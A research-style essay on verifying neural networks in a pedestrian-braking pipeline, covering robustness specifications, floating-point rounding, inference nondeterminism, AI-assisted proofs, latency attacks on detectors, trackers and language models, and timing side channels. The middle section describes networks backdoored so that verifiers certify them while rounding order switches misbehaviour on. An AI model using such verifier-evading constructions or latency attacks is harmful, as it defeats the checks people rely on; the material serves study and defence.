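Verification can cover a whole task when the inputs are a few physical quantities and the rule is clear. One benchmark checks safety certificates for control systems over their entire range of states, where two to six numbers describe each state. Three tools settled all 12 problems, proving six and finding violations in the other six.

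There is no such rule for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, so most specifications start from an image with a known label and require the network to keep its answer under small changes. If x₀ is the image and ε is the largest permitted change to any value, the property is

label(x) = label(x₀) whenever |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

The vision-transformer benchmark uses images with 3,072 colour values and lets each value change by at most one brightness level out of 256. A single proof can cover up to 3^3,072 images, or about 10^1,466, which is far too many to test individually but a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^7,398 possible images of that size. Moving a pedestrian slightly to the left can change many pixels by far more than one level, so the new image usually falls outside the proof.

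Another benchmark allows camera movements instead, but they can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 problems and found violations in six.

The competition's object-detection benchmark is closer to the braking pipeline. It uses a simplified YOLOv2 detector with images of 52 by 52 pixels. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 properties. Each property requires at least one box to keep identifying the same object with enough confidence after small changes to the image. A detector could satisfy this and still miss a second pedestrian or add a box around empty road.

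Some researchers specify the scene instead of the pixels. In one benchmark, a learned generator produces an image of a vehicle at a chosen distance, a second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks that the two distances agree. This specification is exact and has only five inputs, but it covers only images that the generator can produce, and nobody has proved that those images are realistic. *CAMUS* (2019) proposes using a simulator, where the program that renders a pedestrian also has the pedestrian's position. The proof would then apply to simulated scenes, and someone would still have to show that real streets resemble them closely enough.

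## Rounding: why a proof may not fit the deployed network

Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed network uses floating-point numbers. These hold a limited number of digits, so most operations round their results. The rounding errors depend on the order of the additions, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) points out that an ONNX file doesn't specify that order. Two faithful implementations of the same network can therefore give different outputs, and a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for either.

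### The same sum in two orders

A double-precision number has 53 significant bits. Every whole number up to 2^53 fits, but just above that only the even ones do. The number 2^53 + 1 lies halfway between two neighbours, and the default rounding rule turns it into 2^53. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use this gap to show how order matters:

| Order | First step | Final result |
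| --- | --- | --- |
| (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 | 2^53 + 1 rounds to 2^53 | 0 |
| (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 | 0, exactly | 1 |

Because of rounding, a floating-point sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes shuffling eight numbers 10,000 times and adding them up each time. The exact sum is zero, but the shuffles produced 102 different results, all within about 10^−16 of it. Longer sums have more possible results, and a neuron may add thousands of products.

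### How deployment changes the order

A graphics processor speeds up a long sum by sharing it among its cores. One core can add 100 numbers from left to right, or five cores can add 20 each and then combine their subtotals. Both methods are valid, but they round differently. Software libraries contain several kernels (small programs) for a single operation, such as multiplying matrices, and pick whichever should be fastest.

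That choice often depends on batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. A large batch has enough sums to give each core its own, but a small one would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) gives an example of code in which the batch size determines the number of splits.

Rounding can also depend on the chip. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same automatic search for the fastest kernel settings on three Nvidia chips. The search chose the same settings on all three chips for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating it on one chip changed the settings chosen for one shape. The chips' tensor cores, special circuits for multiplying matrices, also add numbers in undocumented ways that differ between generations.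 Cordeiro and colleagues also note that some runtimes fuse neighbouring layers into one operation or switch between different convolution algorithms.

All these kernels can still be data-oblivious. Their operations depend on the size of the batch, not on the values in it, and a server that receives exactly the same batch twice will usually return exactly the same results. But a user controls only one request in the batch. From that user's point of view, the same input can give different outputs. (In mixture-of-experts networks, other requests can also affect which sub-networks process a token, as *DiFR* (2025) notes.)

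### Identical requests, different answers

Language models make these differences easy to see, because one changed token (a word or part of a word) affects all the text after it. Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model set to always choose the highest-scoring token. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then Feynman's birthplace was given as "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in eight. With kernels that kept the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical.

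Rounding can also change whether an answer is right. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, on 1,319 school mathematics problems. Changing only the load on the server changed the answers to 33 of them. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* examines the effects of changing batch size, chip type and number of chips. According to Cooper and colleagues' summary, accuracy on a set of competition problems varied by up to 9% across 12 of these configurations, and answer length varied by up to 9,000 tokens.

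Some differences of this kind have causes other than rounding. Cooper and colleagues found that one model's prompt template inserted the current date, so tests that ran past midnight gave the model a different prompt. This alone produced apparent differences of up to 37.6% between chips.

Later stages of the pipeline compare a pedestrian detector's scores with a threshold. If a pedestrian's score is close enough to that threshold, rounding differences could mean that the pedestrian is detected on the development computer but not on the car's chip.

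### A verified network that misbehaves

Szász and colleagues built networks that exploit rounding. They started with a classifier of handwritten digits and added a detector neuron whose inputs are always 1, so its output is the sum of its weights. With weights of 2^24, 1 and −2^24, added in that order, the result is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The rest of the network uses this result to turn a backdoor on or off. One version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision.

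Three other networks detect the order of additions. The easiest to catch uses a detector with 135 terms, whose exact sum is 15 but which gives 0 when added from left to right. The table shows this network's accuracy in eight environments, using two machine-learning libraries, PyTorch and Flux:

| Library and processor | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PyTorch, ordinary processor | 0.11% | 0.11% |
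| PyTorch, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, ordinary processor | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |

In three of the four rows, changing the batch size is enough to switch the backdoor on or off.

The researchers then ran eight verifiers on these networks: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. α,β-CROWN uses methods from two of them, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN. A verifier passed if it certified none of 100 test images. All eight passed on the network in the table, and four passed on a harder one. None passed on the precision backdoor or on the hardest order detector.

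The hardest detector adds 512 ones, then 2^53, then −2^53. In that order, every step is exact in double precision and the result is 512. If 2^53 comes first, rounding removes each 1 as it is added, and the result is 0. A verifier that follows the first order has no rounding error to allow for, so its bounds contain only 512. Those bounds hold for the exact network but not for a deployed one that adds 2^53 first. None of the eight environments used an order that triggered this backdoor, but the verifiers' analysis gave no grounds for ruling one out.

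Szász and colleagues conclude that verification should target the deployed network. Running the verifier at higher precision doesn't help, because it still analyses the network as if there were no rounding. Covering every possible order of operations is probably impractical, since they suspect that finding the order that gives the largest or smallest result is NP-hard. A verifier can be reliable if the deployed network uses a fixed order and the verifier calculates in that order, with the same precision and rounding rule, but they did not build one.

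### Certifying the rounded network

An attacker chose the weights in those experiments. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) also looked for false certificates in ordinarily trained networks, using a certifier formally verified for exact arithmetic. Murray found them only for input changes between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6 in size, far too small to matter. A search of the test images found none at the usual sizes, around 0.1 to 0.3.

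Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and adjusted the output layer to cancel the addition. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But the large numbers produce large rounding errors. The certifier still certified 9,549 test images, but for 24 of them the search found a permitted change that altered the label. Rounding was harmless in the ordinary networks, but a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic can't distinguish them from the altered one.

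Murray's own method adds an allowance for rounding. Let m be the gap between the highest score and a competing score for an image x, and let L be a bound on how fast that gap can change as the image changes. In exact arithmetic, the label is safe against changes of size up to ε if m > Lε. The new condition, which must hold for every competing label, is

m − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where E₁ bounds the effect of rounding on the gap at x, and E₂ bounds it at every image within ε of x. Both are necessary because the argument goes from the computed gap at x to the exact one, across to the exact gap at a nearby image, and back to the computed gap there.

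The allowances build on a standard result about sums of n products. Whatever the order of the additions, rounding affects the sum no more than changing each weight by a fraction (1 + u)^n − 1 would, apart from a tiny correction for underflow. In single precision, u is 2^−24, so the fraction is about 0.02% for 3,072 inputs. In 16-bit precision, u is 2^−11 and the fraction is about 350%, which makes the bound useless.

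The table shows the share of test inputs that Murray could certify in single precision. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision and used the measurements to tighten the allowances.

| Task | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | With measurements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
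| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS particle physics | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST characters, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |

The CIFAR-10 network loses the most because CIFAR-10 images have large values relative to the change that the certificate allows, and rounding errors grow with those values. Network size does not explain the loss, since the EMNIST network has the same architecture and loses little. At 16-bit precision, the method certified nothing on any task. It also certified nothing on the deliberately altered networks, as it should, because it has to allow for their rounding errors.

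The remaining guarantee is that the deployed network, rounding included, keeps its label. This guarantee assumes dense layers, activation functions such as ReLU that don't round, and standard round-to-nearest arithmetic. The method checks that no value can overflow. The method leaves out fused operations, hardware-specific kernels and low-precision accelerators, so it doesn't cover many of the systems behind the language-model results. Murray checked the theory in Rocq (formerly Coq), but that proof covers only left-to-right addition, and the certifier is an unverified Python program.

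### When is a counterexample real?

The 2026 verification competition had to decide how to handle violations that appear or disappear because of rounding. In earlier years, a counterexample counted even if it fell outside the stated limits, as long as it was within a small tolerance. But relaxing the limits changes the problem, so one tool could prove the original property while another found a violation of the relaxed one, and the judges could count both answers as correct.

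Ladner and colleagues describe the new rule. The input must satisfy its limits exactly. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. Suppose that an output of 0 or more violates the property:

- If the reference output is 0.00002, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that claimed a proof loses points.
- If it is −0.00002, the counterexample is within the output tolerance of 0.0001. The tool gets full points, but its answer doesn't count against a tool that claimed a proof.
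- If it is −0.001, the counterexample is wrong.

In the middle case, two tools can give opposite answers and both get full points. The organisers call the rule a compromise and accept that it doesn't define a valid counterexample independently of the implementation. Using the same software each time makes the judging repeatable, but the car may run different software on a different chip.

### What the remedies cost

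Fixing the order of additions makes results reproducible but usually slows the computation. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary kernels and 42 with fixed-order ones. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, based on this work, for the serving program SGLang. Xin and colleagues found that this mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per output token as the standard one. For vLLM, another serving program, the range was 2.83 to 10.3. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request needing determinism can force its whole batch onto the slow kernels, which cut throughput by 56% in one test.

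Much of this slowdown is avoidable. Many fast kernels already give each request the same result in any batch, but results can differ when the software uses the batch size to choose between kernels. Detent, a system by Xin and colleagues, analyses the selection code and fixes the few values through which the batch can influence the choice. For one attention kernel on a 70-billion-parameter model, fixing three values was enough. After tuning for each load, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard mode.

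Unlike these methods, Cooper and colleagues' kernels make different chips produce the same results, by choosing the order of operations from the shape of the matrices alone and avoiding tensor cores. They gave identical bits on three generations of chip in all seven test cases, whereas Nvidia's standard library never matched on all three. However, the kernels cover only a network's linear layers, and *Vosti* (2026) warns that the scheduler and cache must also supply the same inputs every time. A car that processes one frame at a time on a known chip avoids much of this difficulty, but a verifier still has to follow the chip's order of operations.

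With integer arithmetic, the order of additions doesn't affect the result, provided the sums don't overflow. Geyer, Freitag and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference*, studied this approach for aircraft at Airbus. They multiply each number by a power of two and round the result to an integer, so with 13 fractional bits, 0.7 becomes 5,734. On the image classifier ResNet18, 13 fractional bits were enough to reproduce the original network's top choice on every test image, while a common 8-bit conversion matched it on 85.80%. On a configurable chip, they estimated speeds of 1,106 images per second with integers and 243 with floating-point numbers.

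Conversion to integers complicates verification because it produces a slightly different network, and agreement on test images doesn't prove that the two networks agree on other inputs. Geyer and colleagues tried to bound the difference, but for ResNet18 the bounds grew with each layer until they were no longer useful. The integer network itself therefore has to be verified, which takes different methods from those in mainstream verifiers, as Cordeiro and colleagues explain.

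Error margins let the network keep its fast kernels, but loose margins can hide real faults. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses error margins to check whether a remote provider ran the promised model. The system added about 0.3% to the running time of an 8-billion-parameter language model. For language models and similar networks, the proven worst-case margins were 100 to 1,000 times wider than the differences measured between chips. When the team attacked its own system, up to 2.4% of attempts on that language model changed the result while staying inside the proven margins. No attack succeeded against the narrower margins based on measurements, but those measurements cover only four types of chip, and another type could differ by more.

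## Stages whose workload depends on the content of the input

After the forward pass, the braking pipeline deletes duplicate boxes and links the remaining ones to objects from earlier frames. Programmers write both stages by hand, and both take longer when the detector finds more boxes. Unlike the detector, duplicate removal has an exact specification, so a programmer can prove that the code is correct on every input, even though its running time varies from frame to frame.

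### Removing duplicate boxes

Non-maximum suppression, the usual method of removing duplicates, compares boxes by their overlap, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It works in five steps:

1. Discard the boxes whose scores are too low.
2. Sort the rest by score.
3. Move the highest-scoring box to the output.
4. Compute its overlap with every box still on the list, and delete those that overlap it by more than a set limit.
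5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list is empty.

Suppose the detector returns five boxes, each 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, all at the same height in the image.

| Box | Score | Left edge | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.95 | 100 | a pedestrian |
| B | 0.90 | 104 | the same pedestrian |
| C | 0.80 | 110 | a second pedestrian, partly hidden by the first |
| D | 0.70 | 300 | a third pedestrian |
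| E | 0.60 | 305 | the third pedestrian again |

With a limit of 0.5, the program keeps A and deletes B (overlap 0.82) and C (0.60). It then keeps D and deletes E (0.78). This takes five overlap calculations and loses the second pedestrian. With a limit of 0.7, the program also keeps C and makes seven calculations, but the higher limit lets more duplicates through in other frames. *Learning non-maximum suppression* (Hosang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) points out that any fixed limit forces a choice between missing real objects and reporting false ones.

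The program does the most work when no boxes overlap, because it then compares every pair. For n boxes, that takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 10 for five boxes, 4,950 for 100 and about 50 million for 10,000. If the best box overlaps all the others by more than the limit, the program needs only n − 1 comparisons.

*Can't Slow me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) models the running time as constant up to a certain number of boxes and, above that, as proportional to the square of the number of boxes. The overlap calculations are the bottleneck on small embedded graphics processors, while on desktop ones moving data between the graphics processor and the main processor takes most of the time.

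### Matching detections to tracks

Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFlood*, describe a tracker's usual steps for each frame:

1. Predict where each track (an object the tracker is already following) should be now, using a model of its motion.
2. Fill in a table with one row per track and one column per detection. Each cell holds the cost of matching that pair, which might be high if the predicted and detected boxes barely overlap.
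3. Choose the matching with the lowest total cost.
4. Update the matched tracks, start new tracks for unmatched detections, and delete tracks that have gone unmatched for too long (30 frames in their tests).

With 10 tracks, going from 7 detections to 40 enlarges the table from 70 cells to 400. The time needed to choose the best matching can grow faster. The standard algorithm, the Hungarian method, has a worst-case running time proportional to the cube of the table's longer side, which here goes from 10 to 40, a 64-fold increase in time.

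The extra detections can also add work to later frames. If each of the 33 starts a track, the next frame has 43 tracks, and another 40 detections then give a table of 1,720 cells.

The matching step is harder than it may look, because taking the cheapest pair first can be a mistake:

| | Detection A | Detection B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Track 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Track 2 | 2 | 10 |

Matching track 1 with A has a cost of only 1 but leaves track 2 with B, for a total cost of 11. The other matching has a total cost of 4. The Hungarian method always finds the matching with the lowest total cost, but that matching can still be wrong. When two pedestrians cross paths, for example, it may swap their tracks.

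### Proving hand-written code correct

Duplicate removal should keep a box if and only if no kept box with a higher score overlaps it by more than the limit. Boxes with equal scores need a tie-break, such as their original order. To prove that code follows this rule, a programmer looks for an invariant, a statement that remains true each time the loop repeats. A suitable invariant is that every decision so far is correct and no box still on the list overlaps a kept box by more than the limit.

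The best box on the list therefore belongs in the output. Once the program keeps it and deletes the boxes that overlap it too much, the invariant holds again. Every round shortens the list, so the loop ends, and by then the program has correctly kept or deleted every box. This argument covers any number of boxes in any position. It doesn't show that the rule suits the task, since a program that follows the rule exactly deletes box C, which contains the second pedestrian.

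Writing such proofs in enough detail for a computer to check used to take far longer than writing the code. By late 2026, AI agents had greatly reduced this work. VeriContest, a benchmark published in May 2026, has 1,007 programming-contest problems, each with a Rust program and an exact specification. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, proved about 14% of the programs correct at the first attempt.

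In October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu et al., 2026) reported proofs for every problem. The team translated the programs into Lean, a proof assistant, which produced 1,325 theorems. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 proved them all in about 35 hours, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 per theorem. These agents could revise a proof after seeing Lean's error messages, whereas the May figure was based on a single attempt.

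Specifications are now harder to obtain than proofs. On the same benchmark, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct program from a plain description 92% of the time, but a correct specification only 48% of the time. Serbanuta and colleagues used the specifications supplied with the benchmark and don't yet know how well their results carry over to customers' code, where someone has to write the specification.

The method also works on production software. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified 16,700 lines of Rust written for SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. Proving one part of one algorithm originally took them about six months. An agent can now formalise, write and verify another whole algorithm in about a week, followed by a few days of human review. The team estimates that verification costs a few dollars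 per line of Rust. At that rate, verifying a 1,000-line tracker would cost a few thousand dollars, if it were no harder to verify than cryptography.

Trackers and duplicate removal pose an extra difficulty because they normally use floating-point numbers. Serbanuta and colleagues rewrote one program to calculate a square root with integers because the tools they used had no model of floating-point arithmetic. Duplicate removal can easily be adapted to use integers too. If the box coordinates are whole pixels and the overlap limit is 0.5, the program can check without division whether twice the shared area exceeds the total area covered by the two boxes.

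Large projects remained harder. *Vero*, a benchmark from August 2026, has 43 software repositories with a total of 2,705 specifications. On the harder repositories, agents rewrote code in ways that broke existing proofs or stopped other parts from compiling.

A verified program already exists for the matching step. *IsaGraphLib* (Abdulaziz, Ammer and colleagues, 2026) proves that its version of the Hungarian method always finishes and finds a matching with the lowest total weight. This program took up to about 100 times as long as the best unverified programs, so the paper also offers a combination in which a fast unverified program solves the problem and a verified one checks the answer.

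The check can use a number for each row and column, chosen so that no cell's value is less than the sum of its row and column numbers. Any complete matching uses each row and column once, so its total must be at least the sum of all these numbers. In the two-by-two table above, 0 and 2 for the tracks and 0 and 2 for the detections meet this condition. They add up to 4, so no matching can total less than 4. The checker only has to look at each cell once.

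In tests that combined a fast unverified program with a checker, solving and checking took at most 3.69 times as long as the fastest unverified program alone. But if the checker rejects an answer, a slower verified program has to solve the problem again, so the worst-case time must include all three steps.

Deduction can also bound the amount of work. For another algorithm in the library, which finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network, Abdulaziz and colleagues proved an upper bound on the running time in terms of the network's size. A similar bound for a tracker would still need a limit on the number of tracks and detections, because that number depends on what the camera sees.

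### How extra boxes delay the pipeline

A latency attack is an input designed to make a system slow. Many earlier attacks on object detectors added thousands of false boxes to overload the stage that removes duplicates. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes one called Groundswell that raised the number of boxes entering this stage from 101 to about 19,000. The maximum number of comparisons rose from 5,050 to 180 million, but the total time per frame rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, because graphics processors make many comparisons at once. The attack was also easy to notice, since the detector lost 82% of its original detections.

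According to Gu and colleagues' survey, Monteuuis and colleagues retested four published attacks and found that none carried over to other versions or sizes of the detector. They also concluded that the detectors couldn't produce enough boxes for duplicate removal on a graphics processor to use up a time budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds. But a car that processes 30 frames a second has only about 33 milliseconds per frame.

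Some newer detectors avoid the problem by learning to produce one box per object, which makes duplicate removal unnecessary. They fill a fixed number of prediction slots on every frame (8,400 in YOLOv10 and YOLO26, and 300 in RT-DETR). The TrackFlood study of September 2026 tested whether a pipeline with such a detector can still be slowed down. Gu and colleagues ran the three detectors with several trackers on recorded street scenes, using the kind of embedded computer found in vehicles. For each detector, they prepared a pattern of small pixel changes in advance and added it to every test frame.

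The detectors' running time stayed between 0.99 and 1.01 times normal. The false detections passed to the tracker and delayed the pipeline there. In one frame, the number of detections rose from 7 to 40. The table gives the total time of detector and tracker as a multiple of the normal time, and the share of frames that missed a 33-millisecond deadline. The small changes alter each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 256, and the large ones by at most 32.

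| Detector | Tracker | Small changes | Deadlines missed | Large changes | Deadlines missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv10 | ByteTrack | 1.47 | 0% | 6.90 | 62% |
| YOLOv10 | OC-SORT | 2.11 | 0% | 13.54 | 100% |
| YOLO26 | ByteTrack | 1.18 | 0% | 3.10 | 0% |
| YOLO26 | OC-SORT | 1.37 | 0% | 5.09 | 72% |
| RT-DETR | ByteTrack | 1.09 | 0% | 1.90 | 26% |
| RT-DETR | OC-SORT | 1.11 | 0% | 2.19 | 78% |

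The small changes therefore caused a measurable delay but no missed deadlines with these two trackers. The large changes, intended as a stress test, raised YOLOv10's average from about 6 detections per frame to 238, and with OC-SORT every frame missed its deadline.

A third tracker, BoT-SORT, also estimates the camera's movement, which takes about 12 to 21 milliseconds regardless of the number of detections. With YOLOv10 and the small changes, its total time rose only 1.14-fold, but 12% of frames missed the deadline. With changes half as strong, the total time was almost normal, but 7% of frames were still late. A large fixed processing time can make an attack's relative slowdown look small while leaving little time before the deadline.

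The attack requires detailed knowledge of the detector and a way to alter images between the camera and the computer. Many of the false detections were of chairs and umbrellas, which a driving system could discard before tracking. But the workload also varies across ordinary scenes. RT-DETR found about 23 objects per frame in the unaltered test images, compared with about 6 for the other two detectors, and a crowded street would add more. Gu and colleagues warn that a worst-case execution time derived only from ordinary inputs is unsafe when the input can determine how much work the tracker does.

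### Networks that stop early or keep going

Some neural networks are designed to do less computation on easy inputs to save time. An early-exit network has small classifiers at several depths and stops at the first one whose confidence is high enough. Suppose an ordinary network takes 10 milliseconds. A designer adds exits after 2 and 5 milliseconds of computation, and each exit takes 0.2 milliseconds to check.

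| Where the network stops | Share of inputs | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First exit | 70% | 2.2 ms |
| Second exit | 20% | 5.4 ms |
| End of the network | 10% | 10.4 ms |

The average time falls from 10 to 3.7 milliseconds, but the worst case rises to 10.4. With a deadline of 10 milliseconds, the ordinary network always finishes on time, while the network that is faster on average is late on a tenth of its inputs.

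The share of inputs that exit early can also change. Gu and colleagues' survey describes an attack called DeepSloth on a network split between a small device and a cloud server, where inputs the device can answer confidently are not sent to the cloud. With altered images, 96% of the inputs went to the cloud on one dataset and 99.97% on another. The average time rose to about 11 milliseconds on both, a 22-fold increase from 0.5 milliseconds on the first and a 1.5-fold increase from 7.4 milliseconds on the second. The increases differ because early exits had been saving more time on the first dataset.

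Token pruning saves work inside a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and represents each patch as a token. Each layer compares every token with every token, which takes 38,416 comparisons for 196 tokens. Dropping the less important half reduces this to 9,604. But if every patch looks important, the network keeps all 196 tokens, and scoring them adds work. In one attack in the survey, altered images made networks keep all their tokens, which raised computation by 44% to 100% without changing the predicted label.

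Text generation has no natural limit on its number of steps. A language model produces one token per step until it produces an end-of-text marker, so the number of steps depends on its output. If each step takes 20 milliseconds, a 30-token answer takes 0.6 seconds and a 600-token answer takes 12 seconds.

A configured maximum output length bounds the workload, but often loosely. The survey cites a check of 1,455 public translation models, of which 1,370 had a maximum of 500 to 600 tokens, far above the length of a typical translation. For three such systems, changing one character or token of the input increased the running time on an ordinary processor by 85% to 3,153%. Models that reason before answering can run much longer. One set of harmful prompts led to an average of 18,759 tokens, which would take over six minutes at 20 milliseconds per token.

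Asking a model to be brief shortens its responses on average, by about 48% in one experiment in the survey. But the model can fail to comply, so only a limit enforced by the surrounding software guarantees a maximum length. That limit can cut off a correct answer before it is finished.

### Limiting the work that enters a stage

A work budget is a fixed cap on how many items may enter a compute-intensive stage. If at most 1,000 boxes enter duplicate removal, that stage makes at most 499,500 comparisons. Capping the number of boxes that leave the stage usually doesn't limit its work.

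The YOLOv8 detector can send at most 8,000 boxes to duplicate removal, which allows about 32 million comparisons. By default, its software then passes on no more than 300 of the surviving boxes. Monteuuis and colleagues lowered this limit to 10. Under the four attacks they tested, the number of boxes passed on fell from 152–300 to 6–8. According to Gu and colleagues' survey, this drop is not evidence that duplicate removal became faster, because the software applies the limit only after making all the comparisons.

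If the program stopped as soon as it had kept 300 boxes, it would need at most 2.4 million comparisons, so capping the output would also limit the work. A cap on output already limits the work in text generation, because each token takes one step to generate. But the common implementation of duplicate removal finds all the surviving boxes before it applies the cap.

Capping the number of boxes that leave duplicate removal does help the tracker, because it limits the number of columns in the matching table. In pipelines without duplicate removal, the cap can go directly between the detector and the tracker. Gu and colleagues tested this with the small pixel changes and the ByteTrack tracker, keeping the highest-scoring detections.

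| Detector | Cap per frame | Normal detections kept | Total time under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RT-DETR | none | 100% | 1.08 |
| RT-DETR | 40 | 97% | 1.07 |
| RT-DETR | 20 | 70% | 1.06 |
| RT-DETR | 10 | 42% | 1.01 |
| YOLO26 | none | 100% | 1.17 |
| YOLO26 | 15 | 100% | 1.16 |
| YOLO26 | 10 | 95% | 1.10 |
| YOLO26 | 5 | 67% | 1.03 |

The third column shows how many detections survive the cap when there is no attack. With RT-DETR, a cap low enough to remove nearly all of the delay discards 58% of them. The team didn't check which detections were correct, so some of those discarded were probably false alarms, but a cap of 10 would still drop real pedestrians from a frame with 15. During an attack, false detections could also score higher than real ones and take their places. Wang and colleagues note that the cap is hard to choose because a high one lets false boxes through and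 a low one rejects real objects.

Without a cap, training detectors to produce fewer false boxes raised the speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second on one embedded computer. This result was measured only on particular attacks, so it gives no upper bound on the workload for other inputs.

A per-frame cap on detections also doesn't limit the number of rows in the tracker's table. If 10 false detections enter every frame and each starts a track that lasts 30 frames, 300 false tracks accumulate. Gu and colleagues report in their survey that an attack called SlowTrack remained effective even with a cap of 500 detections. In a test on the ByteTrack tracker, the attack raised the average number of tracks from about 20 to 1,678 and the tracking time from 3.3 to 139.9 milliseconds.

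A defence called TrackShield limits both the tracks and the detections that enter each matching step. These limits alone reduced the tracking time to 12.6 milliseconds, and deleting likely false tracks reduced it to 6.3 milliseconds. But the limits have to be applied before all the slow computation. In another tracker, a network that compares the appearance of detected objects ran before the limits applied, and it still took almost 11 seconds per frame.

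With at most 50 tracks and 40 detections, the matching table never has more than 2,000 cells. The tracker is still data-dependent, since a scene with few objects takes less work, but engineers can calculate a worst-case time for the matching step. To bound the whole pipeline's time, they have to add up the worst cases of all the stages, because one input can reach several limits at once.

### When a slower stage becomes a system failure

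A stage can slow down a great deal without making the system late. Suppose the stages run one after another, and one of them normally takes a fraction f of the total time. If that stage becomes A times as slow, the whole pipeline becomes

1 + f(A − 1)

times as slow. Let T be the pipeline's normal time and D its deadline. The pipeline is then late only if

A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f.

For example, suppose a pipeline normally takes 20 milliseconds and has a deadline of 33. It will miss the deadline if a tracker that normally takes 2 of those 20 milliseconds takes more than 7.5 times as long, or if one that normally takes 10 takes more than 2.3 times as long. SlowTrack made the tracking stage take 454 times as long on average but the whole pipeline only 28 times as long, which is consistent with tracking normally taking about 6% of the pipeline's time.

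Many systems start the detector on the next frame while the tracker is still working on the current one. A slower tracker then reduces the frame rate only if it takes longer than the detector. Gu and colleagues explain that beyond that point, the loss in frame rate can approach the tracker's slowdown.

When users share a server, a modest increase in load can seriously delay other users' requests. The survey describes a service in which devices handle easy inputs themselves and send uncertain ones to a shared server. Altered images a little more than doubled demand on the server, which was already near capacity. Queues formed, and the 99th-percentile latency of other users' requests grew by a factor of 2.3 to 12.8.

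Caps and time limits prevent some delays by discarding work, but discarding work can also be a failure. In a test of a pipeline with several models, operators using these defences had to choose between processing almost nothing and discarding 96.7% of the data.

The harm also depends on how the system responds to a late result. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 46 centimetres in 33 milliseconds, so a single late frame may not matter. One attack in the survey used a projector to create false objects and delayed perception by an average of 2.5 seconds, enough time for the same car to travel 35 metres. In simulation, 97% of the attacked cars crashed. A car that stops whenever perception falls too far behind could avoid some of those crashes, but anyone who can slow its perception could then also make it stop.

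## What timing, memory access and routing reveal about the input

A tracker that slows down when the camera sees more objects exposes the pipeline to delay attacks. It also leaks information, because anyone who can time it can estimate how many objects are in view without seeing the video. Data-obliviousness prevents this kind of leak. An observer who records the memory addresses that a data-oblivious component accesses learns the size of the input but nothing about its values. Timing the component reveals no more than that, provided that the time each operation takes doesn't depend on the data.

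Cloud providers offer trusted execution environments, which encrypt a program's memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. But as *TENNOR* explains, the operator can still see which parts of memory the program uses.

### One branch, one bit

Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, give the example of a function that returns x if a secret bit is 1 and y if it is 0. Written with an "if", it runs different instructions in the two cases, so an observer who can tell which ones ran learns the bit. The branch-free version, like djbsort's comparator, first turns the bit into a mask of all ones or all zeros. It then computes

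(x AND mask) OR (y AND NOT mask).

For x = 1010 and y = 0110, this gives:

| Secret bit | Mask | x AND mask | y AND NOT mask | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1111 | 1010 | 0000 | 1010 |
| 0 | 0000 | 0000 | 0110 | 0110 |

Many programs repeat such a branch for every bit of a secret, so they can leak more than one bit. BasicRSA, an open-source encryption circuit that Deutschmann and colleagues examined, goes through its key bit by bit and does an extra multiplication for each 1. Its running time therefore depends on the number of ones in the key. An observer who could time each step separately would learn the whole key.

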